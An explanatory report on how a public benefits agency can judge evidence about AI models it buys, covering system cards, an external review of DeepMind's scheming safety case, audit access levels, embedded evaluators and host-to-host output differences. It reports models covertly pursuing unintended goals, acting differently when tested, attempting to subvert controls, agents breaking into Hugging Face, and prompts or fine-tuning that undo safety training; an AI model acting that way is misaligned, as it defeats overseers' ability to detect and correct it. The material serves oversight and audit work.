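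Company scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Vendors that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open than the rest, so an agency can get somewhat better evidence by choosing such a vendor.

The agency should keep a dated copy of whatever it obtains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 appeared on 9 June, and two days later Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. Anyone who had copied those results into a safety case before the correction might have credited them to the wrong product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September. Six days later, OpenAI expanded its account of the limitations, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

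One system card can also depend on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assesses the model partly by comparing it with Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from this source as low rather than very low, because disclosures about recent incidents had made the company less certain. An agency using Opus 5 might miss this change because it appears in a card for two other models.

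### The tested system and the deployed one

Full disclosure would let the agency check a result, but the result might still describe a different system from the one the agency uses. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports an audit in which the way researchers accessed a model and whether it could search both affected its output. Accuracy scores alone missed significant differences. If the integrator lets the assistant search the benefit rules, tests the vendor ran without search are weaker evidence about the assistant's drafts.

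The effect of the set-up is sometimes small. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers about 60,000 scored responses from six models, tested in four deployment configurations on four safety benchmarks. In one configuration, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct changed the results by only 0.8 percentage points, and the effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out one model. This is mildly reassuring for the agency, but the benchmarks measured traits such as social bias and sycophancy, and an average over six models could hide a large change in one of them.

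### The external review of a DeepMind safety case

A review from April 2026 shows how much can be missing even when a developer publishes both its argument and its tests. In a published safety case, Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and stealth at the level of the best humans. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

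*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the review, on which six people each spent about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield had helped to devise. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid simply adopting the others' views. The team then checked the scope and logic, built its own model of the system, traced ways the system could cause harm and judged the strength of the evidence. It also wrote three counter-cases, arguments that the safety case did not justify deployment. DeepMind clarified the main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise had little contact with the reviewers.

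The reviewers lacked several things that they would expect to find in other safety-critical industries:

| Missing from the published case | What the reviewers found or did instead | The same question about benefit letters |
|---|---|---|
| A model of the assured system | They could not tell whether the claim covered the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails | Does the vendor's claim cover the integrator's prompts and filter? |
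| A definition of severe harm | They set their own: losses above $1 billion, 100–1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties in one incident | Is a confusing letter a harm, or only one that costs a claimant money? |
| Hazard analyses | They found three threat models in prose, without severity ratings or an argument that the list was complete | Who has listed the ways a letter can go wrong? |
| A justified period of validity | The case covered "immediate successors" within four months, with no measurable limit | Does the result apply to the vendor's next version? |

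The setting was unclear too. DeepMind had written about "internal deployment", which could mean its own staff or the roughly 185,000 employees of Google.

DeepMind had made its tests public, so the reviewers could examine them. They concluded that the results gave moderate support to the claim that the model did not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. The agency would face this gap between evidence about test performance and evidence about deployment even if its vendor released every test item.

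Some of the evidence was also weaker than its description suggested. DeepMind cited "threat modelling and examples" for the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short analogy with human employees. As a counterexample, they cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers without any need for stealth. An agency should likewise read the report behind a claim such as "independently tested" before recording the claim as evidence.

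The review team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as a check on the developer's bias. It applied the standards of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. Some of the gaps may therefore exist only because DeepMind was publishing research, and the missing analyses may exist inside the company. The reviewers praised the clarity of the argument and described its shortcomings as typical of the field.

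The reviewers spent much of their four person-months reconstructing material that DeepMind might have been able to supply. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing. When evidence must stay confidential, they want the developer to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. A vendor could do the first two for a benefits agency without revealing any test items. The reviewers also doubt that behavioural tests alone can justify a high-stakes deployment, which raises the separate question of access to the model's internals.

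### A framework for outside assessors

Few agencies could run a review like that for every model update. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more standardised process for outside assessors. It includes a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of a system's life, interview questions for each role, a grading scheme and a report template. The assessor interviews people from leaders to end-users and collects data, code, models and documents, then grades the process and its outcomes at each stage from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading".

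The whole system receives one of four grades, and the lowest is "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation". This is valuable for a supply chain because an assessor who could not see the vendor's tests would have to say so at the top of the report. A conventional report might leave out the vendor and grade everything else.

The researchers piloted the framework on two systems. The first tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The second was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed four people about the first system and seven about the second, then asked six assurance and governance experts for their views of the framework. The interviews revealed that the firm had built its tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was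 feasible. An end-user at the housing agency wanted to know the model's effects on the people it served but had no way to find out. Both projects had also lost knowledge as staff left, and three successive teams had developed the housing model.

However, the pilots tested only half of the method. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system, which they acknowledge outsiders often struggle to obtain. An interviewer can learn that nobody consulted the caseworkers, but not how often a letter gives the wrong deadline. The researchers also applied their own framework and found their experts through professional contacts, and call the evidence exploratory.

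The experts raised two difficulties that matter for the benefits agency. One thought the framework was less suitable for general-purpose AI, and several suggested changes for companies that use another firm's model, such as adding a role for integrators. Another expert could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. The agency's integrator might agree to interviews to win the contract, but a large vendor has much less reason to.

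### Secret tests and the alternatives

Vendors have a real reason to keep test items private. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well by having seen the answers. Evaluators call this contamination. If c is the share of items that leaked:

published score = (1 − c) × score on unseen items + c × score on leaked items

Suppose 60% of the test items leaked and the model gets all of those right. If the published score is 0.97, which is all a buyer would see, the model scored 0.925 on the unseen items, an error rate of 7.5% instead of 3%.

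This argument justifies withholding the items but not the sample size, the grader, the settings or the date. *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) proposes that evaluators who cannot release their data should still disclose the mix of prompts, the text-generation settings, summary statistics and how they counted refusals. ISED suggests adding synthetic examples that resemble the real items. Ten synthetic conversations would be enough to show the agency that a test of forbidden content did not cover deadlines.

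More sensitive material could be shared with fewer people. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sets out levels of disclosure for outside evaluators. The "substantial" level includes sample sizes and confidence intervals, and the "comprehensive" level includes full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to make the model misbehave. Companies may need to redact the transcripts because they can contain hazardous information, which is a much more serious concern for tests about weapons than for tests about letters.

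Secrecy also doesn't stop a vendor from tuning its model to its own private test items. ISED therefore recommends that impartial third parties hold back part of a test and run it themselves. It adds that they would have to withhold a large proportion, because developers can use released items to generate similar training data. In July 2026 the US standards institute NIST announced a programme of this kind, in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on unseen data in a closed environment. Its three initial tasks focus on image analysis, so it cannot yet help with letters.

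Standard reporting forms would make gaps easier to spot. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a checklist that covers the size of the test set, the grader, the date and whether anyone repeated the safety tests after later changes to the model. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that some older forms describe a whole AI service, which makes it hard to separate evidence about the model from evidence about the product around it. NIST has also drafted common practices in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Plenty of forms exist, but Reuel and colleagues observe that developers have not widely adopted earlier ones that someone had to fill in by hand.

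The agency's own tests address both of its problems, because it knows the items and can choose ones that match its work. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October 2026, describes a structured way to assess a system's real-world effects. The agency might take closed cases of each letter type, remove personal details and run them through the assembled assistant in every language it uses. It could borrow an idea from the medical study and delete the decision date from some files to see whether the assistant asks for the date or invents a deadline. If a language model grades the drafts, caseworkers should also grade a representative sample, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises.

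Such a test takes staff time, and the agency may need contractual permission to run it. The test can also leak, because every case the agency submits passes through the integrator, the host and perhaps the vendor, and any of them might keep it for training unless the contract forbids this. If an office reuses the same 500 cases for years, its own test may become contaminated.

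## Safety claims that depend on access to model internals

Tests on closed cases can miss a fault planted in the model, and they cannot show that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Evidence on these points comes from inside the model or the vendor, and an agency that rents a closed model cannot examine either.

### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while it processes text) and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training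 data, code, documents and internal test results, along with help from the developer's staff.

Applied to the benefits assistant, each kind of access supports some claims and leaves others open:

| Access | A claim it can support | A claim it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Drafts for 500 closed cases gave the right deadline | No input makes the assistant reveal a stranger's address |
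| Token probabilities | In those cases, the model was seldom close to writing another deadline | The model gets the deadline right for the right reason |
| Fine-tuning | A little further training does not bring back behaviour the vendor removed | No amount of training would bring it back |
| Weights and activations | An auditor searched the model's internals and found no planted fault | The training data included the current benefit rules |
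| Training data and staff | The agency's test cases were not in the training data | The assembled assistant writes correct letters |

Token probabilities are a modest addition to the outputs, but they can save a lot of testing. Suppose a draft correctly gives a claimant 30 days to appeal, but the token probabilities were 60% for "30" and 35% for "14". If the assistant picks words in proportion to those probabilities, about one redraft in three would contain the wrong deadline. A tester who saw only the outputs would have to run the same case many times to find this out.

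Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so testers must guess which ones matter, and this has proved an unreliable way to find hidden triggers. A developer who knows the test can also correct the model's answers to it without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot study the filters separately from the model. For example, if the integrator's filter regularly deletes insulting sentences from the assistant's drafts, nobody at the agency will know about the insults until the integrator loosens the filter.

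An auditor with access to the weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure, instead of searching by trial and error. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on an open model, then found that they also worked on the closed ones. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed, because a small number of harmful examples can undo almost all of a model's safety training.

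Activations can support claims about what a model does not take into account. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could predict from the model's activations whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of replies that showed none. An auditor could run the same check on whether the benefits assistant infers a claimant's ethnic origin from their name. If a classifier could predict ethnic origin from the activations, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model can encode this information without it affecting the letter.

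Casper and colleagues describe interpretability methods, which try to explain a model's internal computations, as imperfect, and they call thorough analysis of large models an open challenge. An auditor who has the weights and finds no problems may have missed some.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least output tests, because they give concrete evidence about the specific system, work however the system was built and are easy to repeat. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' argument. The agency can still rely on its own tests of the assembled assistant to check amounts, deadlines and appeal rights, and needs access to the model's internals mainly to find rare, hidden or deliberate faults.

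### What later work has added

Casper and colleagues wrote mainly about which parts of a system an auditor can examine. More recent work adds that the timing of the examination also matters. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some risks. Its main example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, a problem Apollo Research traces to a much earlier stage of development than such tests cover. Risks can also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model alone can assess. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

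Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. OpenAI also states that it has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4, so outside testing was not always left to the last moment. But those tests took place before public release, and Apollo Research is also concerned with what models do inside the companies that develop them.

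Evaluators now often ask for a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. The 2024 classification has no separate level for this access. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. A chain of thought might show that the benefits assistant guessed a decision date it could not find. If it shows no guess, that is weaker evidence that the assistant did not guess, because models' accounts of their decisions often don't match how they made them.

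Companies' internal evidence can also be too weak to support their safety claims. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. Inside access therefore supplements outside testing rather than replacing it.

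### Explanations that pass through several firms

If an agency cannot access the internals of its suppliers' models, it might ask each supplier to explain its own model and then combine the explanations. Hopkins and colleagues studied how much accuracy this approach loses. In their example, an employer uses a hiring tool built from several firms' models. One model reads scanned documents, another extracts the text, and a third predicts the candidate's quality. The employer has to explain its decisions but cannot access the upstream models.

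The explanations in the study are "locally linear", meaning they estimate how much a model's output would change if each input changed slightly. Firms can combine them by multiplying, using the chain rule from calculus. Suppose an extra year of experience raises a supplier's score by 0.5 points, and each of those points raises the employer's score by 0.4. The extra year then raises the employer's score by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. But each firm estimates its figure from a limited number of queries. If both estimates are 10% too high, the combined figure is 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.242, which is 21% too high.

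Hopkins and colleagues prove a limit on how large the error can become in a chain of d models:

expected error at the end ≤ C^(d−1) × expected error at the start + K × (1 + C + … + C^(d−2))

The errors are squared, and C and K are constants that depend on how noisy the firms' estimates are and how sensitive the models are to their inputs. With C = 2, K = 0.01 and a starting error of 0.01, the limit is 0.03 for two models and 0.15 for four. When C is greater than 1, the limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The proof assumes that the models are smooth near the input and that each firm's errors are random, average out to zero and do not depend on anything upstream. The researchers also show that no smaller limit would hold in general, though a typical chain may have a smaller error.

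The theorem covers only the length of a single chain. To study width, the researchers simulated systems in which each model could receive the outputs of several others. They ran 50 trials of 100 inputs each, using small neural networks and artificial data with 12 features. For each input, they compared the combined explanation with one calculated by someone who could query the whole system. Each explanation used 50 or 100 sample queries.

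The two explanations diverged more as the supply chain grew longer or wider. Hopkins and colleagues report this as a trend, without a single effect size. They also measured how much a person following each explanation would have to change their circumstances to reverse a decision. The combined explanation consistently required the larger change, so a rejected applicant who relied on it would have to make more effort than necessary. The researchers acknowledge that the training conditions were not necessarily realistic, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

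The result concerns models that output numbers, so it does not apply directly to benefit letters. It would apply if the agency bought a tool that scored claims for fraud checks and had to tell claimants why it had selected them. The agency could avoid the problem without access to any model's weights by sending enough queries through the whole chain. Hopkins and colleagues assume that firms would rarely do this, because an explanation can take hundreds or thousands of queries and raise costs by orders of magnitude. They suggest that a law requiring explanations should either limit the size of the supply chain or demand greater accuracy from suppliers as the chain grows.

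### Relying on someone else's access

A benefits agency will not be able to place staff inside its model vendor, but some other organisations now can. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team has six members, who use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company.

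The terms differ in ways that matter to anyone who wants to rely on the results:

| Arrangement | Scope | What the company can keep out | What outsiders will be able to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Certain sensitive information, but Anthropic has no veto over publication | METR's risk assessments |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether this would be detectable | Confidential information, and staff remarks that OpenAI will not confirm | Two reports, including questions Apollo could not assess |
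| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | One report, on released models |

OpenAI's other two assessors have narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study model internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access.

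According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. However, Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Apollo Research may already need its own right to disclose limits on its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's pilot, which could prevent the group from reaching a firm conclusion.

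METR has already published results under redaction rules at Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

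Editorial independence still has some value under these conditions. In a companion review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Earlier arrangements gave METR less freedom. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, METR had ten business days of access to it with visible reasoning, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

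More outside reviews may follow. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. But the pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Some of these audits may not add new scrutiny, because OpenAI already presents its embedded assessments as part of meeting the agreement.

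The benefits agency can use very little of this as direct evidence about its letters. METR's reviews at Anthropic concern catastrophic risk, not whether a letter states the right deadline. They also cover particular models at particular dates, and the agency may be using another version. If the integrator has fine-tuned the model, even a finding about the version the agency uses may not still apply, as Hopkins and colleagues found for fairness.

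Transluce's report could be the most useful to the agency, although it too will not mention benefits. If it finds that OpenAI's tests often miss deception, an agency that uses an OpenAI model should place less trust in similar tests in the system card. If the finding is favourable, the agency can trust those tests slightly more. Either way, the agency should include the report in its safety case as evidence of how reliable the vendor's testing is, and note the model version and redactions.

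### Security, secrecy and cost

Vendors' most serious objection to inside access is that someone could steal the model. A competitor or criminal with the weights could run it without the vendor's safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can do most of this work while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could submit analyses through a controlled interface that runs them on the model and returns only the results. The auditor might first develop these analyses on a mock model to which the developer gives full access.

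Such an interface is hard to design. Casper and colleagues warn that some combinations of internal numbers could let an auditor reconstruct the weights, even though a small sample of the weights would probably be harmless. They suggest letting developers object to specific requests and having someone adjudicate. Hardware-backed proofs could help confirm which model ran, but they are not evidence that the model is safe.

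Auditors who need unrestricted access can work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Financial auditors see confidential records under non-disclosure agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another and employees take what they know with them.

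These replies largely answer the objection about theft, at least for a few vetted auditors, but they do much less to address trade secrets. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. METR can read this material in a secure room but still cannot pass it on to a benefits office. The office gets a summary, which may leave out the facts that would show whether the finding applies to its own use.

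Having an outside party review the redactions would help. In March 2026, for example, METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk and assessed the company's redactions, including their scope and the reasons given for them (METR, 2026). A vendor could also agree never to redact the model version, the dates, the kind of access, the questions examined, or whether the conclusion depends on hidden evidence. Disclosing these facts wouldn't tell a competitor much about how to train a model.

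Cost is a harder problem to solve. If Apollo Research's six people work full-time at OpenAI for four months, they will spend 24 person-months there, six times what the outside review of DeepMind's safety case took. No benefits office could pay for that, and a vendor could not host a separate team for every customer. Most buyers can afford only a shared assessment, but it will concentrate on risks that concern everyone and leave the agency to assess its own particular use. Customers could perhaps pool their money to have a trusted assessor examine a question they share, such as whether a model treats people differently because of their names.

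### What open weights change

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agency that uses such a model doesn't need the vendor's permission for white-box tests. It can hire its own auditor, who can study the activations, try fine-tuning and publish the results without the vendor's redactions. It can also keep a copy of the exact version it tested, which the vendor cannot change or withdraw.

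Full access to a model's weights does not provide its training data. In Casper and colleagues' classification, evaluating a model's data and development methods requires separate, outside-the-box access. The agency could examine every weight and still not know whether the developer trained the model on outdated benefit rules or on the agency's own test cases. Data audits can find serious problems, but they require access to the data. Researchers who had that access found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked in widely used training datasets.

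Disclosures about training data can be too general to help. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* awards a point for naming the company's web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. A benefits office cannot learn from this information which pages the crawler collected or which of them the company used.

Published weights also let other people change the model. An integrator might fine-tune it to write in the agency's style and unintentionally weaken its safety training, so an audit of the original model would no longer be enough. Few benefits offices employ anyone who can interpret activations, so with open weights many would have to pay an expert to do work that a vendor's assessors might otherwise have done, though the agency would at least choose the questions. The agency would also have to check that its host runs the file the expert examined, with settings that do not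 change the results.

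## Why results from one host may not hold on another

Two hosts can run the same model weights and still produce different benefit letters. Each host chooses its own inference engine, and other firms' software may add instructions to the model's input or remove sentences from its output. If the integrator tested the assistant at one endpoint (the network address at which a particular host serves a particular model) and caseworkers use another, the agency needs a reason to believe that the test results hold at the endpoint caseworkers use.

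### How identical weights produce different text

The calculation behind each token's probability adds up a huge number of terms, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of addition matters. In 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for running models, 2,049 rounds to 2,048:

(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048

2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050

Engines add numbers in whatever order runs fastest on their hardware, and the order can slightly change the result. The differences are usually too small to notice. But if a model drafting a letter assigns almost equal probability to "30" and "14" in a sentence about an appeal deadline, a tiny difference can determine which number appears, and the text that follows will build on that number.

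Hosts also make choices that affect the model's arithmetic. They can quantize the weights, storing them in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model cheaper to run but less exact. They can also process several customers' requests in one batch, or reuse saved calculations for text that many prompts share.

Default settings can have a larger effect than rounding. Some engines apply a repetition penalty by default, making the model less likely to reuse words it has already written. This may improve a story, but a benefit letter should give the same date and reference number every time it mentions them.

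### Five engines compared

Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, measured how much the engine affects a model's results. They ran five open-weight models on five popular engines and compared the results with those from a reference, Hugging Face's transformers library. They kept the weights, prompts, hardware and chosen generation settings the same, and had the models always pick the most likely next token. They tested each model on four benchmarks, for 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

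The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, a small reasoning model that solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems on the reference and 61.9% on an engine called Ollama. The median gap between the best and worst results was 3.3 points. The gap was less than six points in 17 of the 20 combinations, and no engine was best in all of them.

Scores can also understate how many individual answers change between hosts. In the case with the largest gap, Ollama and the reference gave different answers to 27% of the problems. Two hosts might each get 490 of the agency's 500 test letters right but get different letters wrong, so a list of known errors from one host could mislead caseworkers who use the other.

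Pape and colleagues then switched individual features on and off to find the causes:

| Cause | What the engine does | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extra start marker | Adds a token to the beginning of the prompt without being asked | Removing it raised maths scores by up to 8.3 points |
| Repetition penalty | Makes words already used less likely | Turning it off raised one maths score by 11.7 points |
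| Caching | Reuses calculations for a shared opening, which changes the order of addition | Turning it off changed science scores by anything from −0.5 to +3.5 points in two engines |
| Breaking ties | Picks arbitrarily between equally likely tokens | Making the choice consistent lowered one science score by 3.5 points |
| Batching | Processes four requests together instead of one | Slight changes within two engines |
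| Hardware | Runs on a different Nvidia processor | Less than half a point on the reference |

The first two causes explain much of the largest gap, and a host or integrator that knows about them can correct them. The rounding effects can raise or lower a score, so the agency cannot adjust for a change of engine by subtracting a few points.

The engine can affect safety too. The DeepSeek model's vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training, varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B, the only other model in that test, resisted them consistently. A vendor's figure for resistance to such prompts may therefore not apply on the agency's host, though one vulnerable model is weak evidence of how often this happens.

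All the models were small, with 4 to 30 billion weights, and the researchers ran every engine themselves. Larger models on commercial hosts may behave differently. Published research often doesn't help resolve this, because authors don't say which engine they used. Among 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran open models but shared no code, only 36% named the engine.

### What commercial hosts deliver

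Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, tested live services. They define an endpoint by its provider, model, product tier, numerical precision, method of choosing tokens and region. For one open model, gpt-oss-120B, they compared 19 endpoints. Overall quality ranged from 73.8 to 78.6 out of 100, and accuracy on a hard mathematics contest, the AIME, from 41.5% to 51.0%. (Their summary gives a larger AIME gap, 12.5 points, than these detailed results support.)

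Numerical precision seemed to account for much of the variation. Six endpoints sold as "Turbo", "Fast" or 8-bit versions averaged nine points lower on the AIME than 13 full-precision ones, and 5.5 points lower on another maths test. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to detect compression that hosts do not disclose. These hosts had disclosed it, at least in the product name, so the comparison shows that the method can recognise compression but is not evidence that hosts hide it. An integrator that switches to a "Turbo" tier to save money should expect to recheck its old test results.

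Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, publishes similar comparisons. It runs the AIME, a maths contest, 32 times at each host because scores vary from run to run. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to the surprisingly large differences between hosts in the company's results for gpt-oss-120b. An agency could consult such results before choosing a host, although maths scores are a poor guide to how well a model will handle benefit letters.

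Hosts that charge more for the same open model do not reliably give more accurate answers. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared hosts of the same open models. In its main benchmark results, the median rank correlation between price and response time was −0.61, so more expensive hosts tended to be faster. The median correlation between price and accuracy was only +0.05, and its sign depended on the round of measurements used.

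Most hosts of the same model performed similarly, but one host of Llama-3.3-70B stood out:

| Test | Range across hosts | Cheapest host ($0.21 per million tokens) | Cloudflare ($1.27 per million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 56–96% | 96% | 56% |
| General knowledge | 78–84% | 81% | 78% |
| Programming | 63–84% | 84% | 63% |

A buyer who had checked only general knowledge would have found little wrong with the Cloudflare endpoint. The maths gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 150 questions. But He and colleagues do not know what caused it. They sent every request through one intermediary, and the fault could lie in compression, settings, a software bug or the intermediary itself. In an early run, their own limit on output length cut off a strong model's reasoning and made the model look badly degraded. An agency that finds a poor result at a new host should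 first rule out a fault in its own test software.

Hosts can also differ in how much text they accept and which safety filters they add to a model. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, therefore treat a model at one host at one time as a distinct service. They work for the company behind AI Ping, which measures such services, and they did not compare the quality of answers. The length limit is easy to check and could matter to a benefits office, because its assistant may not receive the last pages of a long case file if a new host accepts less text.

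### Comparing an endpoint with a local copy

With an open-weight model, an auditor can check whether an endpoint behaves like the published model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares the endpoint's answers with those of an authentic copy that the auditor runs locally. The auditor sends 100 ordinary prompts to the endpoint, once each, and has the local copy answer each prompt 100 times.

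Every answer then gets a score for how surprising the local copy finds it. The copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. For each prompt, the auditor works out where the endpoint's answer falls among the local ones:

r = (local answers with a lower score + U × local answers with the same score) ÷ 100

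U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 37 local answers score lower, four score the same, and U is 0.5, then r = 0.39.

If the endpoint runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is one more draw from the same source and is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, so the 100 values of r should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the host has altered the model, the endpoint's answers may repeatedly rank among the most surprising, which makes the values bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far the values depart from an even spread. Zhu and colleagues set the threshold so that an unaltered endpoint would fail about one time in 20.

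Using ordinary prompts makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the test and answer with the genuine model. Such a host could also use the altered model for only some of its replies, so the researchers simulated every proportion from none to all. Averaged over these proportions, the test detected 4-bit compression in 39% to 64% of trials, depending on the model. It detected 8-bit compression in only about 5% of trials for two of the three models, no better than the false alarm rate.

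The researchers also ran the test on four commercial endpoints. It flagged two, both serving Llama-3.2-3B, and found no significant difference at the other two. It did not flag local copies run on a different graphics processor, which suggests that ordinary hardware differences do not trigger it.

A failed test shows that the endpoint differs from the authentic copy, but not why it differs or whether its letters are worse. A mildly compressed model may still pass. Because the method needs an authentic copy, outsiders cannot use it on a closed model, but the vendor could in principle run it against a separate host and give the agency the result.

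### Three faults at Anthropic

For a closed model, the agency has to rely largely on the vendor and host to notice when endpoints diverge, which can take them weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three faults that degraded its Claude models that August and September. Anthropic ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers could reach it through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. The company aimed for the same quality everywhere, but each kind of hardware needed its own optimisations.

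The first fault sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer prompts. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

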